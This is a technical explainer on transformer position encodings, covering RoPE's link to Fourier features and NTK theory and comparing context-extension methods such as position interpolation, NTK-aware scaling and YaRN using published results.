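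Measurements on trained models also suggest that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Haris and colleagues found that a few of the 256 tokens had far more influence than the rest in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, and that the first and last tokens had the most. Influence therefore varied sharply with position, although most of the models' weight was at low degrees.

In Hron and colleagues' kernels, position encodings enter through a separate matrix of similarities between positions. If the encodings at different positions are independent, this matrix is a multiple of the identity, so all patterns over position have the same eigenvalue. Hron and colleagues also tried a matrix in which similarity falls with distance as a Gaussian function, which gives the largest eigenvalues to patterns that vary slowly with position. This preference for slow variation comes from the choice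 of encoding, whatever the tokens contain.

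## Position encodings in transformers as Fourier features

Most language models encode position with sets of sine and cosine waves, much like the Fourier features that help coordinate networks learn fine detail. This resemblance is the main link between NTK theory and language models, but it is only partial.

### Attention and word order

An attention layer scores each pair of tokens by comparing one token's query with the other's key. If queries and keys depend only on what the tokens are, word order doesn't affect the scores. The query for "bites" has the same score with "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", so the layer's output for "bites" is also the same. Shuffling the inputs of such a layer only shuffles its outputs in the same way (Li, 2026, *Position Encoding in Transformers*).

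Most language models also have a causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones and can reveal position by itself. Suppose the first token has value 1, all others have value 0, and each token attends equally to itself and everything before it. The attention output at position i is then 1/i. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that one masked layer can recover every position exactly, and that later layers can then imitate a position encoding. A masked transformer without a position encoding can therefore represent order, though it may learn to do so slowly.

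### Adding sine waves to the input

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave it a position signal made of sine waves. Before the first layer, they added a vector to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. At position p, the coordinates of this vector are

PE(p, 2i) = sin(p/10000^(2i/D)) and PE(p, 2i + 1) = cos(p/10000^(2i/D)),

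where D is the length of the embedding. Each i gives a sine and cosine pair with frequency ω_i = 10000^(−2i/D). The wavelengths grow geometrically from 2π tokens to about 10,000 times that.

Vaswani and colleagues chose sine waves because of how they behave when shifted. For any distance k,

sin ω(p + k) = sin ωp cos ωk + cos ωp sin ωk,

and a similar formula holds for the cosine. The encoding at p + k is therefore a linear function of the encoding at p, with coefficients that depend only on k. They hypothesised that this would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. They also tried learning a separate vector for each position, which gave nearly identical results, and kept the sine waves because these might work on sequences longer than those in training.

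This argument doesn't involve learning speeds, and the paper appeared a year before the NTK. The later kernel interpretation starts from the inner product of the encodings at positions m and n, which is Σ cos ω_i(m − n), the Fourier-feature formula with equal amplitudes.

The model multiplies the sum of embedding and encoding by learned matrices to get queries and keys, so the attention score contains products of content with content, content with position, and position with position. Even the position-with-position term need not depend only on distance, because the learned matrices transform the encodings before the model takes their dot product.

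*Learnable Fourier Features for Multi-Dimensional Spatial Positional Encoding* (2021) made the connection between position encodings and Fourier features explicit. It represents multi-dimensional positions, such as locations in an image, with trainable Fourier features, starting from the fact that such features can approximate a Gaussian kernel.

### Rotating queries and keys

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, rotates queries and keys instead of adding anything to the input. Take one pair of coordinates from a query at position m, and treat it as an arrow in the plane with length |q| and angle α_q. The matching pair from a key at position n has length |k| and angle α_k. RoPE turns the query by ωm and the key by ωn. The inner product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair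 contributes

|q||k| cos(α_q + ωm − α_k − ωn) = A cos(ωΔ + α),

with A = |q||k|, α = α_q − α_k and Δ = m − n. The absolute positions have dropped out, leaving only the distance Δ.

EleutherAI's 2021 blog post *Rotary Embeddings* shows why the rotation must have a constant speed. If position m adds an angle g(m) to every arrow, the score depends only on distance when g(m) − g(n) depends only on m − n. Each step along the sequence must then add the same angle, so g(m) = ωm.

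For example, let ω = 1, with a query of length 2 at angle 0 and a key of length 3 at an angle of 1 radian. The pair contributes 6 cos(Δ − 1), which is 3.2 at Δ = 0, 6 at Δ = 1 and 3.2 at Δ = 2, so the contribution peaks at the token just before the query. But the wave repeats every 6.3 tokens, so the contribution rises again to 5.8 at Δ = 7, and the model needs pairs with other frequencies to distinguish Δ = 1 from Δ = 7.

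RoPE divides the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs and gives pair i the frequency ω_i = b^(−2i/d), where b is the base. Before the division by √d, the score is

Σ A_i cos(ω_i Δ + α_i).

The tokens' content sets every A_i and α_i, and the distance sets how far each wave has turned. With d = 128 and b = 10,000, the first, middle and last pairs are:

| Pair i | Frequency ω_i (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens |
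|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,400 | 0.08 |

Each wavelength is about 15% longer than the one before, and the 18 slowest pairs don't complete a single turn in 4,096 tokens.

Su and colleagues say that with RoPE, the dependency between tokens decays as they get farther apart. The combined waves tend to produce this decay, but Li warns that it doesn't hold for every query and key. For instance, the pair in the example above scores higher at Δ = 1 than at Δ = 0.

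### How far the resemblance goes

In *YaRN*, a paper on extending the context of language models, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) write that RoPE can be defined as "a special 1D case of a Fourier Feature". This is exactly true if the content never changes, so that the i-th pair of coordinates in every query and key is a fixed vector (a_i, 0). Rotation at position m turns this vector into (a_i cos ω_i m, a_i sin ω_i m), which is the one-dimensional Fourier feature mapping of Tancik and colleagues. The score between two positions separated by Δ is then Σ a_i² cos ω_i Δ, the same sum from which they derived the composed kernel. Both methods represent a one-dimensional coordinate with a set of sinusoids and compare two positions only through their difference.

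In *ClockRoPE*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that allows content to vary. Suppose we want to multiply the ordinary score q·k by a function of distance f(Δ), such as a Gaussian that favours nearby tokens. The function must be continuous and positive-definite, with f(0) = 1. If we draw the rotary frequencies at random from the Fourier transform of f, the expected score is q·k f(Δ). Tancik and colleagues' random Fourier features approximate kernels in the same way, but they are inputs to a network, whereas Chen and colleagues use the random frequencies to rotate queries and keys. They apply the method to video recommendation, where f can have a period of 24 hours so that the model relates videos watched at the same time of day.

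With a limited number of pairs, the score stays close to this average only if no small group of pairs has much larger amplitudes than the rest. This assumption is reasonable early in training but less safe later, because models come to use the frequencies unevenly, in a way that depends on the training data, as *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports.

Coordinate networks and transformers differ most in how they use the sum of cosines. In a coordinate network, the sum determines the kernel that governs training. In a transformer, it contributes to the attention score, which determines how much weight one token gets in another token's average within a single text. A narrow peak in the score therefore doesn't imply that the network learns high frequencies quickly.

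The Fourier-feature sum has fixed positive amplitudes and no phases, so it is always symmetric about Δ = 0 and highest there. In RoPE, the amplitudes and phases depend on the pair of tokens, and training changes the matrices that produce them.

RoPE multiplies content, so it can't supply information on its own. Implementations usually leave the values unrotated, so position affects only the attention weights. If a text consists of one token repeated, every weighted average of its values is the same, so a RoPE transformer gives the same output at every position. By contrast, a network with Fourier features at its input can reproduce a photograph from the coordinates alone.

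RoPE also differs from a coordinate network in using whole-number positions and in encoding position in every layer. The fastest possible pattern over whole numbers alternates at each token and has a wavelength of 2, so RoPE's waves cover only about the lowest third of the available frequencies. A coordinate network applies its mapping once, at the input, while each layer of a RoPE transformer rotates new queries and keys, after earlier layers have mixed information from different positions.

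No one appears to have derived an NTK for a full language model with RoPE. The nearest result is by Hron and colleagues, who found position encodings as important in infinitely wide attention networks as in finite ones. But they add or append the encodings to a layer's input, so their kernel doesn't cover RoPE's rotations. The claim that RoPE needs high frequencies for the same reason as a coordinate network is therefore an analogy.

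### Why slow waves barely separate neighbours

One part of the analogy needs no theory of training. Suppose the same word appears one token and two tokens before the query, with the same key each time. A pair with amplitude 1 and phase 0 then contributes cos ω to the first score and cos 2ω to the second:

| Wavelength (tokens) | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Difference | Largest difference with any phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
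| 6.3 | 0.540 | −0.416 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| 628 | 0.99995 | 0.99980 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 54,400 | 0.99999999 | 0.99999997 | 0.00000002 | 0.0001 |

If the nearer copy's score is higher by 1, softmax gives it e times the weight of the other, or about 2.7 times. With the best possible phase, the fastest pair can produce this gap with an amplitude of about 1, measured after the division by √d. The middle pair needs an amplitude of 100, and the slowest needs about 8,700. A position signal made only of slow waves can therefore separate neighbours only if the queries and keys are very large.

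Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, use a similar measure on trained models. They divide the change in score over one token by the overall size of the amplitudes, √(ΣA_i²), and call a head positionally insensitive if the result is below a threshold.

A coordinate network is also slow to learn different outputs for neighbouring positions when its input waves have low frequencies. Suppose a model receives only cos ωm and sin ωm at two neighbouring positions and trains only its output weights. Its Gram matrix has rows (1, cos ω) and (cos ω, 1), with eigenvalues 1 + cos ω for the shared part of the targets and 1 − cos ω for the difference. With a wavelength of 6.3 tokens, the model learns the shared part about 3.4 times as fast as the difference. With a wavelength of 628 tokens, the ratio is about 40,000. A transformer needn't follow these rates, because it can also enlarge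 its queries and keys, but its difficulty comes from the same small difference between neighbouring encodings.

One drawback of fast waves is that they can reverse a preference based on content. Suppose that when two keys are both at distance 0, the right key outscores the wrong one by 1 in the slow pairs and by 2 in the fastest pair. When both are at distance 3, the slow pairs have hardly turned, but the fastest pair contributes 2 cos 3, or about −2. The total difference is about −1, so the wrong key scores higher.

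Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which a given comparison must either reverse too often or fail to separate neighbours. The theorem concerns one comparison in one head, so a model might get around the limit by using some heads for content and others for position.

### What the encoding changes in training

RoPE spread partly because models trained faster with it. In EleutherAI's 2021 tests, a small language model reached a perplexity of 15.78 with RoPE, 16.59 with a learned vector for each position, and 16.46 with learned biases for each distance. A model with about 1.4 billion parameters converged roughly 30% faster with RoPE than with learned position vectors.

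More recently, Gelberg and colleagues trained a transformer with RoPE and one without position encodings on 16 billion tokens of web text. The one without encodings had a higher loss throughout training. To find out why, they measured gradients at the start of training for two common attention patterns, attending to the current token and to the previous one. The gradients were larger with RoPE, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They also proved that if token embeddings start out nearly alike, attention in a transformer without position encodings stays nearly uniform at first, which limits how fast such patterns can form early in training.

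These gradients measure how easily a head's attention pattern can change, not how strongly the loss pushes it to change. Gelberg and colleagues illustrate their theory with a sequence of identical tokens, where queries and keys receive no gradient from the loss if there is no position encoding. They receive none with RoPE either, because changing the attention weights can't alter an average of identical values.

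Their stronger evidence comes from removing RoPE late in training. They trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps, then without any position encoding for 2,000 more. Its loss matched that of a model trained with RoPE for all 16,000 steps, and was lower than that of a model trained without an encoding throughout. Weights that reach this loss without an encoding therefore exist, but training without one from the start did not find them in 16,000 steps. As with high frequencies in coordinate networks, the function was hard to learn even though the network could represent it. The experiment doesn't show that spectral bias was the cause, because it compared RoPE only with no encoding, and not with encodings that use lower or higher frequencies.

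Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, tested what different encodings help a six-layer transformer to learn. In one task, the model had to classify the distance between two trigger words. In the other, it had to count trigger words wherever they appeared. They also tested a design from the developer DeepSeek in which each head has both rotated and unrotated coordinates:

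| Encoding | Accuracy, distance task | Accuracy, counting task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 3.5% | 77.7% |
| Rotated and unrotated coordinates | 88.3% | 97.4% |

RoPE learned the distance task faster than any other encoding Gu and colleagues tried. Encodings that add a bias for each distance did badly, probably because the bias is the same whichever tokens are involved, while in RoPE the content sets the amplitudes and phases. On the counting task, RoPE scored eight points lower than no encoding in these figures, although Gu and colleagues describe its performance as strong.

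The RoPE model relied on a single head in its first layer for the distance task, and disabling that head cut accuracy by about 60%. Models with RoPE in only one or two heads did almost as well as models with RoPE in every head. Gu and colleagues argue that this reliance on one head is inherent in RoPE, because small early advantages for one head grow as gradients pass back through the layers. Their proof depends on idealised assumptions about those gradients, and the same reliance did not appear on the counting task.

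Language models also need to rotate only a small fraction of their coordinates. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, applying RoPE to different fractions of each head's coordinates. Rotating about 10% of the coordinates gave nearly the same loss as rotating all of them. In the smaller Llama-style model, 10% is about three pairs per head. Rotating one pair or none gave a higher final loss. At a sequence length of 8,192, the 10% model began to do slightly worse than models that rotated 25% or more.

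In a coordinate network, three frequencies would leave wide gaps in the kernel, although extra layers can fill some of them. The result from Khan and colleagues suggests that a language model doesn't need many closely spaced frequencies, but they varied the number of rotated coordinates and didn't test which frequencies matter.

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the frequencies trainable through one multiplier for each of 32 pairs of dimensions, shared across all layers and heads. During training, the slowest pairs consistently moved towards no rotation, while the fastest changed little. In Tancik and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, trainable frequencies had barely moved. Learned frequencies gave a lower perplexity than standard RoPE at every model size tested, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The gain was small, and at the largest size standard RoPE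 would need 3.4% more computation to match it.

In a model with 217 million parameters, learning the frequencies lowered perplexity from 18.24 to 18.13. Karypis and colleagues repeated this comparison with three random seeds, and the worst run with learned frequencies beat the best run with standard ones. When they trained a new model with the learned frequencies fixed from the start, it achieved 64% of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from the frequencies themselves, and the rest from adjusting them along with the other weights.

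Removing some waves can even help a model on longer texts. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes models trained on 2,048 tokens at a time with a base of 10,000, for which the important boundary lies at wavelengths of about 2,650 to 3,530 tokens. Leaving out this band during pretraining markedly improved retrieval of a single fact from texts longer than those in training, without broadly reducing performance at the original length.

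## Frequency-aware scaling of rotary embeddings

RoPE can rotate a query or key at any position, but models that use it usually fail on texts much longer than those in their training data. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured this on LLaMA 7B, which Meta had trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 7.20 on books cut to 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. In mid-2023, hobbyists and researchers found several ways to make such models work on longer texts by changing the rotary frequencies, one of which was named after the neural tangent kernel.

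### Angles outside the training range

With 128 coordinates per head and a base of 10,000, the fast pairs complete many turns within a training context of 2,048 tokens, so every angle occurs during training. The 23 slowest pairs, numbers 41 to 63, do not complete even one. Pair 48 turns through only 117° in training, but at a distance of 4,096 tokens it reaches 235°, which is outside the range the model was trained on.

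To show how badly extrapolation can fail, Chen and colleagues fitted sums of rotary waves to random points within the training range. The fitted curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. With 64 waves, a value of 8,000 requires an average amplitude of at least 125, so the waves must cancel almost perfectly inside the range. They note that penalising large amplitudes could bring the values outside the range back to a normal size. The example shows that RoPE allows such large values, but it does not show that LLaMA's attention scores behave this way.

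Further training on long texts helps little if the position encoding stays the same. After more than 10,000 steps of such training, LLaMA 7B's usable context length had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### Position interpolation

Position interpolation (PI) compresses the positions in a longer text into the range the model was trained on. If s is the new context length divided by the original, PI replaces each position m by m/s. With s = 4, token 8,000 gets the rotation that token 2,000 originally had, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. This is the same as dividing every rotary frequency by s. Equation 9 in the arXiv text of *YaRN* has s·m, which would stretch positions, but the paper's appendix and EleutherAI's blog post about the method divide by s.

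A developer known as kaiokendev used this idea to extend a model's context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. He published it shortly before the paper by Chen and colleagues, who had developed the same method independently and tested it on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

They also offered a theoretical argument. Training has already made the attention scores reasonable at whole-number distances, so the argument only needs to limit how far a score can stray in between. Each score is a sum of 64 waves. For LLaMA, they prove that a score between two neighbouring whole-number distances differs from the straight line joining the scores at those distances by at most 0.43 times the largest wave amplitude. Their bound on scores beyond the training range is about 600 times larger. However, a sum of 64 waves can never exceed 64 times the largest amplitude. This limit is a quarter of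 the bound they used, and it reduces the ratio to about 150. The comparison is also uneven, because the first bound limits a deviation and the second limits the whole score.

The experiments are more convincing. Without any further training, PI kept the perplexity of LLaMA 7B below 20 at 8,192 tokens. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, it was lower than the original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens. The table compares PI after 1,000 steps with ordinary fine-tuning after 10,000, using books as the test data:

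| LLaMA 7B | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned for 8,192, positions unchanged | 7.21 | 7.69 | – |
| PI for 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.95 | – |
| PI for 32,768 | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

Perplexity should fall as the model sees more context, and with PI it did.

### Raising the base instead

Soon afterwards, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a different change. Dividing every frequency by s also slows the fast pairs, which separate neighbouring tokens. Citing NTK theory, bloc97 argued that this makes it hard for the network to tell the order of tokens very close together, and that compressing the frequencies far enough would make even fine-tuning fail. As support, bloc97 cited the figure of 600 from Chen and colleagues, which is only a ratio between two bounds on attention scores, but apparently read it as a limit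 on how far one can stretch the context.

The proposed alternative, NTK-aware scaling, slows the slow pairs by about s and leaves the fastest alone. It does this by raising the base b. The fastest pair has frequency b^0 = 1, so changing the base doesn't affect it. The slowest pair has i = d/2 − 1 and frequency b^(−(d−2)/d). To divide that frequency by s, the new base b' must satisfy

b'^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d),

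which gives

b' = b · s^(d/(d−2)).

The rotation of pair i then slows by a factor of s^(2i/(d−2)), which rises smoothly from 1 for the fastest pair to s for the slowest. For d = 128, b = 10,000 and s = 4, the new base is about 40,900, and the middle pair, i = 32, slows by a factor of about 2.02.

One way to compare the methods is by local resolution, defined here as 1 minus the average of cos ω_i over all pairs. If every pair has the same amplitude and no phase, this is the fraction by which the score drops when a key moves from distance 0 to distance 1:

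| Encoding | Local resolution, s = 4 | Local resolution, s = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original RoPE | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| PI | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Position interpolation (PI) divides every frequency ω by s, which reduces the resolution by a factor of about s² because 1 − cos ω is close to ω²/2 when ω is small. NTK-aware scaling preserves most of the resolution because the fastest few pairs contribute nearly all of it, and their frequencies change little. Trained models don't weight all pairs equally, so these figures describe the encoding, not what a particular model can distinguish.

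### Positions as digits

Jianlin Su, first author of *RoFormer*, soon gave an explanation that doesn't need the NTK. In *Transformer Upgrade Road*, on kexue.fm, Su compares RoPE to writing a position in digits. Suppose a model has learned to read three-digit numbers up to 999 and must now handle numbers up to 2,000. Interpolation halves each number, so 1,749 becomes 874.5, with digits 8, 7 and 4.5. This crowds only the last digit, where neighbouring numbers are now half a unit apart.

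The other option is to change the number base. In base 16, the number 1,749 has the digits 6, 13 and 5. Neighbouring numbers still differ by a whole unit, and the rule for telling which of two numbers is larger stays the same. The model only has to handle digits slightly larger than those it has seen. Each pair of dimensions in RoPE acts like a digit, which suggests raising the rotary base from b to s·b. With b = 10,000 and s = 4, the new base is 40,000, close to bloc97's 40,900.

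Su asked bloc97 about the derivation and learned that it simply combined two requirements, to leave the highest frequency almost unchanged and to interpolate the lowest. According to Su, the connection to the NTK comes mainly from bloc97's familiarity with Tancik and colleagues' work on Fourier features.

Su also tested the methods on a small model trained on 512-token sequences, measuring its next-token accuracy at 4,096 tokens without fine-tuning. At the training length, its accuracy was 49.4%.

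| Method, s = 8 | Ordinary long text | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged RoPE | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| PI | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| NTK-aware scaling | 39.3% | 51.3% |

PI did worse than leaving the encoding unchanged. With NTK-aware scaling, the model was more accurate on repeated text than on ordinary text, which suggests that it could use the earlier copies rather than only the nearest tokens.

This was a single model with an unusual attention design, but NTK-aware scaling also outperformed unchanged RoPE on longer inputs in a later test by Su on Llama 2 13B. At 8,192 tokens, twice the training length, the loss was 8.86 with unchanged RoPE and 1.54 with NTK-aware scaling. At the original 4,096 tokens, however, NTK-aware scaling raised the loss from 1.50 to 1.61.

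An alternative called ReRoPE did better still, with a loss of 1.43 at 8,192 tokens and almost no increase in loss at 4,096. It leaves all the frequencies unchanged and rotates tokens beyond a set distance as if they were exactly at that distance. Nearby tokens therefore keep their full resolution, and no angle falls outside those used in training. ReRoPE is slower, because the model has to compute its attention scores twice, once for near tokens and once for far ones.

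### NTK-by-parts

A weakness of NTK-aware scaling is that it slows only the slowest pair by the full factor s, so the others can still reach angles outside the training range. In LLaMA with s = 4, pair 41 slows by a factor of only 2.5. It completed 89% of a turn during training, and with scaling it passes that angle after about 5,050 tokens. Pairs 42 to 62 also exceed their training ranges before 8,192 tokens.

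Peng and colleagues therefore warn that s must exceed the intended extension, and that finding the best base usually takes trial and error. For LLaMA, keeping pair 41 within its trained range up to 8,192 tokens requires an s of about 8.4. This agrees well with bloc97's test, where matching the range of PI with s = 4 required a setting of 8.

NTK-by-parts, which bloc97 posted next, avoids the problem by treating each pair according to how many turns it made during training. If L is the training length and λ_i is the wavelength of pair i, the number of turns is r_i = L/λ_i. The new frequency is

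ω_i' = γ_i ω_i + (1 − γ_i) ω_i/s,

where γ_i is a ramp between two thresholds α and β. It equals 0 if r_i is below α, 1 if r_i is above β, and (r_i − α)/(β − α) in between.

Pairs that made many turns in training keep their frequency, because training covered all their angles and ordering nearby tokens requires them. Pairs that never completed a turn have their frequency divided by the full factor s. Peng and colleagues argue that these pairs can also reveal absolute position. Since they never return to the same angle, their angle relative to the first token is different at every position.

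For LLaMA models, Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32. With a training length of 2,048, this leaves pairs 0 to 16 unchanged, blends pairs 17 to 40 and divides the frequencies of pairs 41 to 63 by s. Each pair slows by the following factor when s = 4:

| Pair | Original wavelength (tokens) | PI | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 63 | 4 | 1.42 | 1 |
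| 24 | 199 | 4 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| 32 | 628 | 4 | 2.02 | 3.28 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 4 | 2.88 | 4 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

NTK-by-parts changes the fast pairs less than NTK-aware scaling does, and the slow pairs more. Its local resolution stays at about 0.030, nearly the same as in the original model. The ramp is linear in the number of turns, which drops quickly from pair to pair, so only pairs 17 to 20 in the blended group have γ above one half.

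### Temperature and YaRN

In a longer context, softmax also spreads attention over more tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. The relevant token gets 6.8% of the attention in a context of 2,048 tokens, but only 0.5% in a context of 32,768.

YaRN combines NTK-by-parts with a correction for this. It divides every score by a temperature t as well as by √d, with

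√(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1.

For s = 16, this multiplies all scores by 1.63. In the example, the relevant token's score rises to 8.2 and its share of attention to 9.6%. The correction adds no computation at run time, because the model can multiply its stored rotary sines and cosines by √(1/t), which rescales the queries and keys during rotation.

Peng and colleagues found the formula by fitting a curve to the values that gave the lowest perplexity in four LLaMA models of different sizes, none of them fine-tuned. In a test with 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, the best value hardly depended on the document or the position within it. However, the formula's coefficient of 0.1 is not universal, since EleutherAI reports 0.07 for a version of Mistral 7B with a context of 128,000 tokens.

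Zhang, Li and Liu (2024) later proposed the explanation based on diluted attention in *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples*. They measured how widely Llama 2 7B Chat spread its attention on 128 documents. Attention spread out steadily as the context grew in the first two layers, but in the other layers it was about equally concentrated at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They suggest that the model needs this stability to work properly and may lose it beyond its training length, in which case sharper attention would help. The measurement also suggests that a single temperature for all layers is too crude, so their method leaves attention in the first two layers unchanged and sharpens it gradually with position in the others.

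### Scaling as the text grows

A fixed s affects short texts too. A model set up for 32,768 tokens uses altered frequencies even on a one-page letter. Dynamic scaling, which another Reddit user, emozilla, proposed, uses the current length l to set

s = max(1, l/L).

The model then behaves exactly as before up to its training length L, and s rises only as the text grows beyond L. Each new token beyond L changes s and therefore the rotation of every earlier key, so the cache that stores these keys must hold them unrotated.

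Peng and colleagues' table for LLaMA 7B doesn't support their claim that dynamic NTK-aware scaling works exceptionally well without fine-tuning. Perplexity with this method rises from 4.05 at 2,048 tokens to 5.97 at 4,096 and above 10 at 8,192, while with dynamic YaRN it stays between 3.3 and 3.7 from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Dynamic NTK-aware scaling probably does worse because it needs a value of s larger than l/L, as the calculation for pair 41 shows.

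### YaRN's results

Peng and colleagues compared all four methods on LLaMA 7B. They fine-tuned each version with s = 16 for 400 steps on books cut into 32,768-token segments, and also tested versions without fine-tuning. They evaluated the models on ten long mathematical documents, on which the original model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | No fine-tuning, s = 4: at 2,048 | At 8,192 | Fine-tuned, s = 16: at 2,048 | At 32,768 |
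|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 7.09 | 6.18 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 4.27 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.39 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.19 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

NTK-aware scaling fails at the longest lengths, which is consistent with the calculation of when its slow pairs leave their trained range. With s = 4, its perplexity was still 3.84 at 4,096 tokens, before pair 41 reaches its limit, but was above 10 at 8,192.

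The temperature matters much more before fine-tuning than after. With s = 16 and no fine-tuning, NTK-by-parts had a perplexity above 10 at 32,768 tokens, while YaRN had 3.45. After 400 steps the difference was only 0.04, presumably because the model had learned to adjust its scores. Peng and colleagues didn't test PI or NTK-aware scaling with a temperature, so the comparison doesn't show how much of YaRN's advantage over those methods comes from its choice of frequencies.

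The choice of method matters less when the extension is small. Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens in 400 training steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 3.35 at 8,192 tokens, compared with 3.34 for an existing PI model trained for 1,000 steps.

For their main models, Peng and colleagues took Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained it for 400 steps on segments of 65,536 tokens, with s = 16 and 64 segments per step. This comes to about 1.7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama 2's original training data. They then set s = 32 and trained for 200 more steps on segments of the same length. The following perplexities are for the 7B models, with two publicly available models for comparison:

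| Model | Method | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | PI | 3.50 | 2.64 | over 100 | over 10,000 |
| Code Llama | NTK-aware | 3.71 | 2.74 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| YaRN, s = 16 | YaRN | 3.51 | 2.65 | 2.42 | over 10 |
| YaRN, s = 32 | YaRN | 3.56 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.37 |

The model with s = 32 worked on texts twice as long as any in its fine-tuning data. Comparing the methods is less informative here because the models had different training data and target lengths. Together's model was built for 32,768 tokens and matched YaRN up to that length.

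Perplexity also doesn't always reflect what a model can do with a long text. In one common test, the model has to find a five-digit number hidden in meaningless filler. The 13B version of Code Llama found it 99.4% of the time at lengths up to about 128,000 tokens, the same rate as YaRN, although Code Llama's perplexity had begun to rise by that length.

Extending the context can harm performance on short tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the original LLaMA 7B scored 35.7%. After the 400-step fine-tuning with s = 16, NTK-by-parts scored 32.7%, YaRN 30.0%, NTK-aware scaling 27.7%, and PI 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The larger training run on Llama 2 7B lowered the score less, from 43.8% to 42.5% for s = 16 and 41.7% for s = 32.

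*MrRoPE* (2026) reports that YaRN doesn't consistently give the best results across models and lengths, and that its perplexity is markedly higher than two newer methods' in the first half of the extended range. The better of these two methods slows the pairs progressively, which keeps the slow pairs within the range of angles seen in training and preserves the fast ones.

Reasoning over long texts also seems to require more than a change of encoding. In one test from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model with YaRN and no further training averaged 24.4 at the longer lengths. Training with YaRN raised the average to 59.3, and a randomised version of the method reached 72.7.

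### What released models use

The most common approach in recent models is to raise the base, the simplest part of bloc97's proposal, and then continue training on longer texts. Developers usually call this adjusted base frequency and choose the new base by experiment. Code Llama, for example, uses a base of 1 million. Another common choice is 500,000, which the NTK-aware formula would give for s of about 47, starting from a base of 10,000.

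A higher base isn't always better. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives a minimum base for a given context length and depth, and a maximum set by the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Li describes experiments on Llama 2 in which lowering the base could also help a model handle texts longer than those used in fine-tuning. With a base of about 650, even the slowest pair completes a turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer texts produce no angles unfamiliar to the model.

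Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, surveyed how developers extend the context of their models. The table gives some of the more recent ones:

| Model | Context (tokens) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128k | YaRN in two stages, from 4k to 32k and then 128k |
| Qwen3 | 128k | Raised base up to 32k, then YaRN and a chunked form of attention without further training |
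| Gemma 3 | 128k | Raised base and PI, in the layers that attend to the whole text |
| SmolLM3 | 128k | Raised base up to 64k, then YaRN; no position encoding in every fourth layer |
| MiniCPM-4 8B | 128k | LongRoPE up to 32k, then YaRN |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 256k | NTK-aware scaling |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | Some layers without position encoding, plus a temperature |

Most of these models combine methods. LongRoPE, which Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini also uses, replaces the fixed formulas with a search for the best slowing factor for each pair. It can leave the first tokens of a text unscaled. PI, NTK-aware scaling and NTK-by-parts are special cases of choosing one factor per pair, so the search can find any of them, but it makes the procedure more complicated.

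Many new models also limit most of their layers to nearby tokens, so fewer layers need scaling. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. Three of every four layers in Mellum 2 attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Distances in these layers stay within the training range however long the text is, so their frequencies can stay as they are. The remaining layers attend to the whole text, and only these use YaRN, which extends the context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens.

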